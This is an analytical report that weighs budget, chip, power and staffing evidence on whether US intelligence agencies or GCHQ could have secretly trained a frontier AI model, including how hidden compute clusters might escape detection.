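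Other lines give an amount and little else. The same document lists $7.7 billion for satellites that track aircraft, with a note that the details are "available at a higher classification". Some lines in the Pentagon's regular budget are labelled only "Classified Programs". The Air Force's budget also includes tens of billions of dollars a year that it passes to other agencies, mostly for secret purposes.

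The intelligence agencies publish little more about their budgets than the totals for two programs. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, much of the NSA and other intelligence work that serves the whole government. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. Much of this money passes through the Pentagon's budget, so adding the intelligence totals to the Pentagon's would count it twice.

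The agencies' requests have grown quickly. They asked for $101.6 billion for fiscal 2025 and $115.5 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. For fiscal 2027 they asked for $131.9 billion. That is the sum of the $81.9 billion in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the $50.0 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

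Congress gave the national program $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), down from $76.5 billion the year before. It gave the military program $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, almost $3 billion less than the Pentagon had wanted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Together these come to $104.2 billion, which is good enough for a rough comparison even though the figures are from consecutive years.

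Even the total intelligence budgets used to be secret. A 2007 law required the government to publish the national total, according to ODNI. In 2005, a senior intelligence official mentioned at a conference that the yearly budget was $44 billion. The arms control analyst Lewis (2005), in *$44 B Intelligence Budget*, recalled that he had estimated it at about $41 billion the previous year from scraps of public information. Outsiders could thus get quite close, but his $3 billion error would pay for several leading AI models if each cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

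### The fiscal 2027 AI request

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Four very different figures are in circulation for the AI part of this request, and they include some of the same spending.

The largest figure is $58.5 billion, which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gives as the total for AI and joint command and control. Joint command and control systems, including Maven, connect commanders to sensors and weapons across the military. About $12.5 billion of that is for these systems and other AI work, and the remaining $46 billion is for what MeriTalk calls a "sovereign AI arsenal".

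The Pentagon calls the $46 billion item "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". It would pay for government-owned data centers and chips, some computing capacity that contractors would own and run, regional computing centers at home and abroad, and portable computers in containers. MeriTalk describes this as a multi-year effort, so the Pentagon would not spend all the money in fiscal 2027.

The $29.5 billion is for the "AI Arsenal initiative". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* says the Pentagon would build secure data centers at several sites and fill them with AI supercomputers. The $29.5 billion is probably part of the $46 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), which covers only procurement and research money, lists the $29.5 billion. The other $16.5 billion is probably for costs that Congress funds through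 other accounts, such as construction and operations.

A single procurement line for Sovereign AI Infrastructure contains $4.2 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that this line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. If the $29.5 billion covers both procurement and research, the $4.2 billion is the procurement part, and about $25 billion would come from research accounts.

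Some larger totals also mix AI with drones. The Pentagon put its AI computing in a $102.5 billion section called "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", more than half of which is for drones and defenses against them:

| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, supplies and training |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers, chips and other computing |
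| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Secret |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Automating work such as intelligence reports and maintenance |

The part of the drone money closest to AI development is $4.5 billion for software and other work to help autonomous machines operate together. This work is hard, but it wouldn't require the Pentagon to train a frontier model.

AI-Enabled Deterrence is a more plausible place to look for a secret model. The Pentagon's only public explanation is that the $2.4 billion "will accelerate disruptive capabilities". That would be enough money to train several leading models, though it could just as well be for cyberweapons. The Pentagon also wrote that its regional computing centers would support a "strategic training core", which suggests it wants to do some training on its own chips. That could mean anything from fine-tuning a company's model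 to building a new one. But the Pentagon was still requesting the money for both, so neither can explain how it would already have a frontier model.

### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Everything in the table was part of a $350 billion request for mandatory funds, which Congress would have to provide in a separate budget bill passed through reconciliation. The Pentagon's budget chief, Jules Hurst, said in April that the department had used mandatory funds for one-time increases and for more flexibility about when to commit the money. The Pentagon requested no regular, discretionary money for the AI Arsenal.

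*Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that in July House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defense in the separate bill. The House adopted their budget plan by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. Trump then urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Hegseth called that amount the minimum, but that observers considered the Pentagon's full request a long shot.

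A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026) quotes him as saying that any smaller bill would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

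Senators tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions, missile defense, fighter aircraft and drones as priorities. The committee also disliked paying for lasting needs with temporary money, and wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military's needs could not be met "by one-time infusions of cash alone".

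In June, the White House made an emergency funding request, largely to pay for the war with Iran. Lackey (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request contained no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter because he works for a company that sells such software.

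By November 30, Congress had not finished the 12 yearly spending bills. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that a stopgap law was keeping the government open until December 11 and that another was likely to follow. Such laws generally continue spending at existing levels, which for Sovereign AI Infrastructure meant zero. Congress had therefore enacted none of the $46 billion at the start of December.

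### What the request implies about existing chips

To explain why it needed the money, the Pentagon described its existing chips as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters bought "on an ad hoc basis". Officials said in other budget documents, quoted by DefenseScoop, that they wanted to stop funding "scattered clusters".

The chips used to pre-train a frontier model constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. Small clusters at different bases can run and fine-tune finished models but are badly suited to pre-training a large one. If the description is accurate and complete, the Pentagon could not have trained a frontier model on its own chips.

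The Pentagon's public description of its current equipment may not be complete. Officials asking for $46 billion have a reason to make that equipment sound bad, and they would not mention a secret cluster in a public document. The description also doesn't cover the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon.

The empty procurement line for earlier years proves even less. The Pentagon clearly bought AI chips before fiscal 2027, since it was complaining that they were scattered, so it must have paid for them from other lines. Anyone searching the budget for a line called "AI infrastructure" would have missed them, and could miss a secret cluster in the same way.

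### What it would cost to match a company

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic alone would spend as much as the Pentagon's entire multi-year request of $46 billion in about 14 months.

An agency would need staff too. Suppose that it employed 2,000 researchers and engineers at an average cost of $1 million each, which is an assumption but not an extravagant one in this industry. As a share of the $104.2 billion in recent intelligence funding, the yearly cost would be

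(4 × $10 billion + 2,000 × $1 million) ÷ $104.2 billion = 40%

This exaggerates what a secret program would need. Much of Anthropic's computing runs models for paying customers, whereas an agency would have far fewer users. An agency could also save money by copying methods others had already worked out. The table shows some cheaper possibilities. Apart from the first row's computing cost, the amounts are illustrations, not estimates of any real program.

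| Secret program | Cost per year | Share of recent funding ($104.2 billion) | Share of the 2027 request ($131.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's computing, plus 2,000 staff | $42 billion | 40% | 32% |
| Half of Anthropic's computing, plus 2,000 staff | $22 billion | 21% | 17% |
| A small project that mostly copies known methods | $5 billion | 5% | 4% |
| One large training run, without the research behind it | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% |

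The $5 billion project is the strongest challenge to the claim that budgets rule out a secret model. But unless the agency made a discovery of its own or got a great deal of help from a company, the project would probably produce a model somewhat behind the frontier, and the agency could download a comparable open-weight model almost for free.

Keeping up has also become much harder. Anthropic's $433 million for 2023 was about 0.4% of what Congress gave the intelligence agencies for fiscal 2024. An agency could have matched that without outsiders noticing, but to keep pace it would then have had to raise its spending about ninetyfold in three years. A secret program that was near the frontier in 2023 could have fallen far behind by 2026 even if its funding was never cut.

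### What would have to be cut, and who would know

Intelligence funding did not grow nearly enough to cover a $22 billion AI program. Funding for the National Intelligence Program fell by about $3 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and funding for the Military Intelligence Program rose by only about $1 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2026. To pay for the AI program out of these totals, the agencies would have had to cut almost as much from other work.

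The budget that Edward Snowden leaked allotted the National Intelligence Program $52.6 billion for fiscal 2013, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the NRO's spy satellites. If those agencies had the same shares of the program's $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, the CIA would have received about $20 billion and the NSA about $15 billion. A $22 billion AI program would then cost more than the entire CIA, and the $42 billion version would cost more than the CIA and NSA combined.

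The members of Congress who oversee intelligence would notice cuts of that size even if nobody told them about the AI program. The intelligence committees review spending in detail but put the figures in classified annexes. The Senate Intelligence Committee explains in *Senate Report 119-51* that secrecy prevents it from publishing them. The appropriations and armed services committees also examine secret defense spending. Many of their members and cleared staff would want to know why satellites were late or why the CIA was closing stations abroad.

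A smaller program could escape most of these checks if the secretary of defense told only a few committee leaders about it. At $5 billion, it would take about 0.5% of the Pentagon's $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026. The money could come from both the Pentagon's secret budget lines for weapons and the intelligence programs, so the intelligence totals are not a strict ceiling on its spending.

### How governments have paid for secret programs

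The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best precedent for hiding an expensive technical program. It cost about $2 billion during the Second World War. Army officials listed much of the money under dull budget headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1944 they told a handful of congressional leaders what the money was for, but most members of Congress voted for it without knowing.

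At its peak, the project took roughly 1% of American military spending. The same share of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget would be about $10 billion, which would cover the small AI project in the table twice over but less than half of the $22 billion one. Concealment was also easier then, because Congress had no intelligence committees until the 1970s and few politicians wanted to question the Army's spending during a world war.

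More recently, the press revealed in 1995 that the NRO had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money, apparently without its overseers in Congress realizing how much it had. The whole intelligence budget was under $30 billion at the time, so a similar share today would be about $4 billion. Billions can therefore escape attention even with modern oversight. But unspent money is easier to overlook than a working program, which has employees, suppliers and electricity bills.

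Poor bookkeeping could also help hide a programme. In November 2026, the Pentagon failed its ninth audit, and it hopes to have clean accounts in 2028. Its accounts therefore can't be used to rule out a hidden AI programme, though the failed audit isn't evidence of one. Vague spending laws could also make a programme easier to hide. When Congress gave defense about $152 billion through reconciliation in 2025, it omitted the usual explanation linking each provision to particular budget lines, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon reported allocating most of that money to weapons.

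The latest request for the Military Intelligence Program was nearly $16.4 billion higher than the previous one, and the Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* notes that the Pentagon would not explain why. Believers could also cite this increase, which would be enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model. But the request was for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so it could not have paid for a model that the Pentagon already had. Large secret requests can also leak, as happened with the $9 billion request for the spy agencies' chips.

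### Costs on a contractor's books

An agency could keep most of the cost out of its own budget by having a company pay first. If a company spent $10 billion on a data center and charged an agency $2.5 billion a year to use it, the agency's budget would show only a yearly service fee, which the agency could combine with other fees. Lackey notes that the military already buys most of its command software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance. The contractor-owned computing in the $46 billion request might work similarly, although the Pentagon has disclosed that part.

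Contractors have helped disguise secret spending before. Howard Hughes's company pretended to own the Glomar Explorer, the CIA's submarine-recovery ship, and claimed it was for mining the seabed. US securities law normally requires public companies to keep accurate records, but it allows the head of a national security agency, with the president's authority, to exempt a company from some of those duties when it cooperates on secret work.

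An AI company could hide a training run even more easily than a data center, because it already has the chips and trains models all the time. A $500 million run would be little more than 1% of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing, so investors would be unlikely to notice it, and the agency might pay for it through an ordinary-looking contract. The agency would then have a secret supplier, but it still couldn't build frontier models itself.

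## Whether chips, electricity and staff could be hidden

Even if an agency hid the cost of a frontier model, it would still have to hide the machines, which need a supplier, a building and electricity. The most direct evidence about the agencies' machines is a leak about chips they lacked.

In May 2026, officials told the New York Times that a shortage of Grace Blackwell chips was keeping the NSA and CIA from using the newest ChatGPT models on classified networks, and that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to ease it. Congress still had to approve the money, according to the version of the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Experts expected the agencies to need even larger sums later.

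These amounts are modest by the companies' standards. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the largest AI cluster they knew of in March 2025, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 chips. At that price, $9 billion would buy about 260,000 chips and $800 million about 23,000, with nothing left for buildings. Blackwell chips cost more but are also more powerful. The whole request would have given the spy agencies roughly as much computing power as one company had a year earlier.

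### Why the agencies ran short

Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell mainly as a cabinet of 72 AI chips, connected so closely that software can treat them almost as one chip. This suits the newest models, which are too big for a single server and run slowly when split across servers with ordinary connections. A full cabinet draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes. Fans can't remove that much heat, so pipes must carry coolant to the chips.

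An older data center may need new transformers, pumps and pipes before it can take even a few of these cabinets. The agencies had not budgeted enough for this in earlier years, when few experts foresaw how much computing the new models would use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, even if the $9 billion had been approved immediately, the agencies would have waited a long time for Amazon and other providers to build suitable classified data centers.

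In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside the sealed facilities where agencies keep classified intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This is compatible with the New York Times report, because a buyer with $9 billion could get some chips even though they were scarce everywhere, but the agencies also needed secure buildings that could power and cool them.

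Larger supplies are on the way. Amazon had already promised to invest up to $50 billion in its government cloud, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction to begin in 2026. On August 26, Amazon and Nvidia announced that they would also install 100,000 AI chips for government work at Impact Level 6 and above (Edwards 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). The companies gave no delivery date for those chips, but the larger expansion that includes them is planned for 2027 and 2028. Congress has not announced a decision on the $9 billion and may never do so, because the request was secret. The shortage had probably eased only a little by December 2026.

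The shortage is strong evidence against a secret frontier model in wide use, because thousands of analysts using one would need the same kind of chips. Officials who want money have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but a White House spokesman who called the report "selectively sourced" did not deny that chips were short, and the companies have since behaved as if the demand was real.

The report is weaker evidence against a small project, because it was about classified cloud networks and the agencies also have machines of their own. In June 2026, Amazon offered them up to $1 billion in credits to move work still on those machines to its cloud. A secret team could also have trained a model on older chips, as the companies did before Blackwell. Whether that is plausible depends on how large a cluster could stay hidden.

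### How many chips are unaccounted for

*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) gives a rough limit on how many chips could be hidden. The paper examines how to enforce an international agreement on AI, which would require finding every large group of chips, including those whose owners want to hide them. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

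Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper supposes that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. A hidden cluster anywhere in the world could contain at most that many chips, but the untraced chips could just as well belong to thousands of small firms.

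The ceiling is also uncertain. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, gives the same figure, 20.2 million, for the number of H100-equivalents sold through 2025. One Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. No one has exact sales figures, either. Epoch worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A 5% error in the total would be a million H100-equivalents, as many as the paper says are missing. Sales in 2026 will have raised the total.

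Electricity sets a tighter limit. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s would need up to about 130 megawatts before cooling, and a million would need up to about 1,300. The biggest company site in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

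To put all the missing chips in one place, an agency would have to build an AI data center that used more power than any other in the world. Epoch AI has focused on finding the largest sites and thinks it is unlikely to have missed many bigger than those it knows about. The agency would also have to keep building to match the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024. At that rate, a secret cluster that equalled the record would have half the computing power of the new record seven months later.

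A single training run needs much less than Anthropic's whole computing fleet. McCandlish's disclosure implies that 30,000 H100s running for three months could have trained most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Those chips would draw about 40 megawatts, less than 4% of New Carlisle's capacity, and make up 3% of the million missing chips. Chip counts and electricity use are therefore much stronger evidence against a secret fleet that rivals Anthropic's than against a secret model.

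### What would give a cluster away

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a data center to see from above. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water chillers. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore looks odd in a satellite image.

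The paper cites a test of software that searches satellite images for data centers. The software recognized every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one test with few small sites, and spy agencies may have better methods. The table lists the paper's findings and how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming that 30,000 H100s take three months.

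| H100s | Electricity for the computers | Time for 10²⁶ operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | About 4 weeks | A large cooling plant and power supply, difficult to disguise |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 9 months | Cooling unusual for the size of the building, unless disguised |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 7.5 years | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 75 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

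The clusters that are easy to hide are too slow to train a frontier model by known methods. Even the nine months in the second row would be a serious handicap, because open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in early 2026. Clusters of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 H100s make a secret model hard to rule out, because they are large enough to be useful and, according to the paper, a determined government might be able to conceal them.

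Running a finished model is far easier to hide than training one. The shipping container in the last row could run seven copies of a trillion-weight model. An agency that secretly received a model's weights from a company could run it for a small team on equipment that would not stand out in satellite images.

Electricity records are another way to find a site. AI chips run day and night, so they draw power steadily, whereas most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and chip factories also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts, and a secret cluster could pose as one. A power company could tell investigators that a customer was using 40 megawatts, but not necessarily what for.

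One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Tracking every chip from the factory would expose a hidden cluster of any size, but nobody does this worldwide yet. At $35,000 each, 30,000 chips would cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of Nvidia's annual sales. The purchase could go unnoticed in Nvidia's accounts, especially if a contractor placed the order, but salespeople, shippers and installers would know that somebody had received the chips.

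Epoch AI, an independent research group, looks for candidate sites in company announcements and the news, then checks satellite images and building permits. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment or, where possible, from the number of chips. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. But Epoch generally includes only sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts, so the absence of a secret 40-megawatt cluster from its map is not evidence that none exists.

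### Under the sea or behind a fence

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a government could hide 100,000 H100 chips in underwater capsules and train a model on them. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

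Power and cooling would be manageable for a cluster hidden on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry more electricity than it would need, and seawater is a good coolant. Maintenance would be harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would have to install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays.

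Once in place, the underwater cluster would be hard to find. In open water, currents would spread its heat until it could not be distinguished from natural temperature changes. The transformers would hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds. Building the cluster would be much easier to notice, because it would take 75 to 100 capsules and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

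An American agency could more simply put a cluster in a publicly known building. The NSA's data center at Bluffdale, Utah, has about 65 megawatts of power. Reporters wrote about its construction and electrical faults, and a local newspaper obtained records of its water use, but none of this revealed what its computers did. If the NSA used all that power for H100 chips, it could run about 50,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two months.

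The NSA designed the site a decade before the AI boom, largely to store data, so it would need expensive rebuilding to hold that many AI chips. New chillers would show in satellite images, but an outsider could attribute them to a routine upgrade. The methods in *How to Catch a GPU* are good at finding undeclared data centers but much less good at showing what happens inside a guarded one, which is what matters for this dispute.

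### Chips inside a company's classified cloud

An agency could rent chips in Amazon's classified cloud without owning a building. Researchers who count chips by owner would record them as Amazon's, so they would be among the 15.7 million that Epoch could trace, not the million or so that the paper leaves unaccounted for. This is the biggest weakness in any argument from chip counts, because a company could supply a secret project without any chips appearing to be missing.

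The gap could become much wider. The 100,000 chips that Amazon and Nvidia plan for government work could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a month, since they are faster than H100s. Amazon says agencies will be able to train and customize models in its expanded government cloud, as well as run them. Some of the planned 1.3 gigawatts is for GovCloud, which serves unclassified work, and Amazon has not published how it will divide the capacity. Even a tenth of the 1.3 gigawatts would be enough to power 100,000 H100s.

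In 2026, outsiders could still argue that the agencies lacked the chips for a frontier training run, but by 2028 they may not be able to. The clouds the agencies used in 2026 were short of chips. The agencies could not rent chips that Amazon had not yet installed, and a secret training run that tied up 30,000 older chips would have made the shortage much worse when the NSA and CIA were struggling to run ordinary commercial models.

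Amazon would also know that the chips were in use. Its cleared staff maintain the machines and could see thousands of them working on one job for months, even if they couldn't read the data, so they would have to keep the secret too. The agency could make its work less noticeable by spreading it over several companies' clouds, but chips in different clouds are hard to use together for training.

### Who owns the world's AI computers

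Governments once had the best computers, but the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Computing power grew 2.7-fold a year in private clusters and 1.8-fold in public ones. If both rates had continued through 2026, the private share would now be almost 90%.

These shares come from a dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the map of data centers. One more large system could change the totals noticeably. Pilz and colleagues think they found a higher proportion of government machines than of company machines, because governments usually publicize theirs. If so, the true public share of known computing was even lower than 20%. But the dataset was compiled from public sources, so it would omit a secret government cluster.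 The figures also describe ownership, and public bodies can rent private machines.

The best-known government supercomputers belong to the US Energy Department, whose laboratories use them for science and nuclear weapons research. Its Summit computer in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia chips, was the most powerful AI system in the dataset in 2019. Summit's successor, Frontier, still ranked first in June 2023, with computing power equivalent to about 14,600 H100s. Independent researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Frontier could have performed that many in five to six weeks.

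The department's newer El Capitan, in California, is a better candidate for a secret project. It simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network and has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at AI work. In principle, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so the government already has at least one classified machine capable of a frontier-scale training run.

That doesn't make it likely that anyone has used El Capitan this way. The run would take the whole machine for two months, and the weapons scientists it was built for would notice. The team would also need to adapt its training software to AMD's chips and run many smaller experiments first. El Capitan has about 4% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. A project that depended on borrowed time on El Capitan could perhaps produce one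 good model, but it would struggle to produce a better one every few months.

The department is also turning to companies for AI computing. In October 2025, it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at a laboratory in Illinois. In June 2026, its nuclear weapons agency authorized a cloud for classified nuclear information for the first time, and Amazon is the provider.

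### Whether a secret team could find enough people

Training a frontier model requires specialists in data, chips, networks and training methods, few of whom work for the government. The NSA has thousands of mathematicians and programmers, but experience with very large training runs is concentrated in a handful of companies. Most NSA jobs require American citizenship and a top secret clearance, which excludes many of the foreign researchers those companies employ.

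Pay is another obstacle. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. An agency could get around the cap by hiring through a contractor, as intelligence agencies often do, or by using the special pay powers that NSPM-11 encourages. Some researchers would accept less money out of patriotism, or for access to data and problems unavailable elsewhere. But AI companies would want them back and could pay them much more.

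A secret project might not need a very large team. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called V3 in December 2024 that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The company listed only about 200 contributors and used 2,048 Nvidia chips for the final training. An American agency could surely find 200 people, but DeepSeek also had many more chips for its experiments, could recruit openly and learned from published research. V3 was also a little behind the frontier, which had become more expensive to reach by 2026.

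A project with 200 people would be easier to keep secret than one with the 2,000 in the earlier illustration. If each person again has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of three years without a leak is about 55%. Foreign spies might notice the project even without a leak. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realized that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

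A similar disappearance would be harder to detect in AI, where company researchers already publish much less than they used to. Colleagues might still notice if several experts in large training runs took vague jobs near the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade. Two of the eight proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include monitoring where researchers work. No public evidence shows such experts moving from the companies to the agencies. Reporters have instead described company engineers helping agencies use existing models.

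### Whether a secret algorithm could replace chips

A better training method would reduce the need for both chips and people, and code-breakers could conceivably find one. In the 1960s, Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did secret mathematical research for the NSA, developed a way to train hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer an unseen sequence, such as spoken words, from something observable, such as sound. The method later became a foundation of speech recognition. But Baum's group had published it, and researchers at universities and IBM used it to build working speech systems.

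A secret method would have to save a great deal of computation to make a hidden cluster useful. If it cut the computation needed to a tenth, each cluster in the table could train a model in the time the one in the row above takes now. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take four weeks instead of nine months, and 1,000 would take nine months. A container of 100 would need a hundredfold saving to finish in nine months.

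Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that, about every eight months, better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance. At that rate, the entire field would take a little over two years to cut computation tenfold and more than four to cut it a hundredfold. To have that advantage, the agency would need to be that far ahead of what the companies know, including discoveries they have not published.

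Small clusters are enough to search for such a method. In a month, a thousand H100s could do enough computation to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, three times. An agency could also get ideas by spying on foreign developers, which companies can't legally do. But the leading Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so an American company could often learn the same things from their papers.

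If a secret team found a tenfold saving, it would have to keep making discoveries to stay ahead. Outsiders improving at the same rate would catch up in about 27 months, or possibly sooner if a team member took the idea to a company.

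## What is known about GCHQ

GCHQ is less likely than the NSA to have trained its own frontier model, because it has much less money and Britain has far fewer AI chips. But GCHQ publishes less than the American agencies, so there is less evidence to test this.

### What GCHQ has said

GCHQ's fullest recent statement about AI came from its director, Anne Keast-Butler, in a lecture at Bletchley Park on May 27, 2026. According to the text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), she said GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data. She also mentioned new partnerships with frontier AI labs but didn't name them.

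The same lecture contains the nearest thing to an official denial that GCHQ builds its own frontier models. "The days of state-owned supercomputers like Colossus are long gone," Keast-Butler said, referring to the wartime code-breaking machine. She argued that Britain can control its digital future without making all its technology at home if it manages its suppliers carefully. If GCHQ had a secret model, she might say this to hide it, but she could also have avoided the subject.

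Earlier statements were more cautious about what language models could do. In 2023, GCHQ's chief data scientist co-wrote an essay that compared such a model to an extremely junior analyst, whose work someone else has to check. In January 2024, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre judged it a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collected enough malware to train an AI model to write more. GCHQ could presumably build such a narrow model itself, but the assessment was about threats to Britain and doesn't show that GCHQ has built one. By December 2026, the centre was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks for every organization.

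GCHQ's most ambitious announced AI project also seems to depend on companies. Keast-Butler said the agency had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defense system run partly by AI agents. She gave few details, and GCHQ had not replied to questions when The Stack published *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, has asked AI companies to help build the system.

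In April 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told a cybersecurity conference how many software flaws Anthropic's Mythos had found. He then said that the thing the government had that industry could not replicate was classified intelligence, according to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). He did not claim that the government had better models. His remark fits the view that what agencies keep secret is how they use company models and their own data.

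### What Parliament has disclosed

The Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine members of Parliament who can see classified evidence about the intelligence agencies. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) replaces every figure in GCHQ's budget with asterisks but lists the agency's major projects up to March 2024. GCHQ was expanding its capacity to hack foreign computers, preparing to move to a cloud platform, making data easier to share between agencies, and helping to assure the security of Britain's nuclear deterrent.

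None of these projects involves training a large model. That is only weak evidence that GCHQ has not trained one, because the list is more than two years old and the committee can leave things out. In the same report, the committee deleted the name of an MI6 project.

The report also shows that GCHQ struggles to hire. It had 7,549 staff in March 2024. Over the preceding year it had planned to recruit 1,131 people, lowered that target to 911 because it could not recruit and vet people fast enough, and recruited 774. A team of 200, about the size of DeepSeek's, would equal about a quarter of those recruits. GCHQ could instead reassign some of its mathematicians, but they, like the NSA's, probably lack the right experience.

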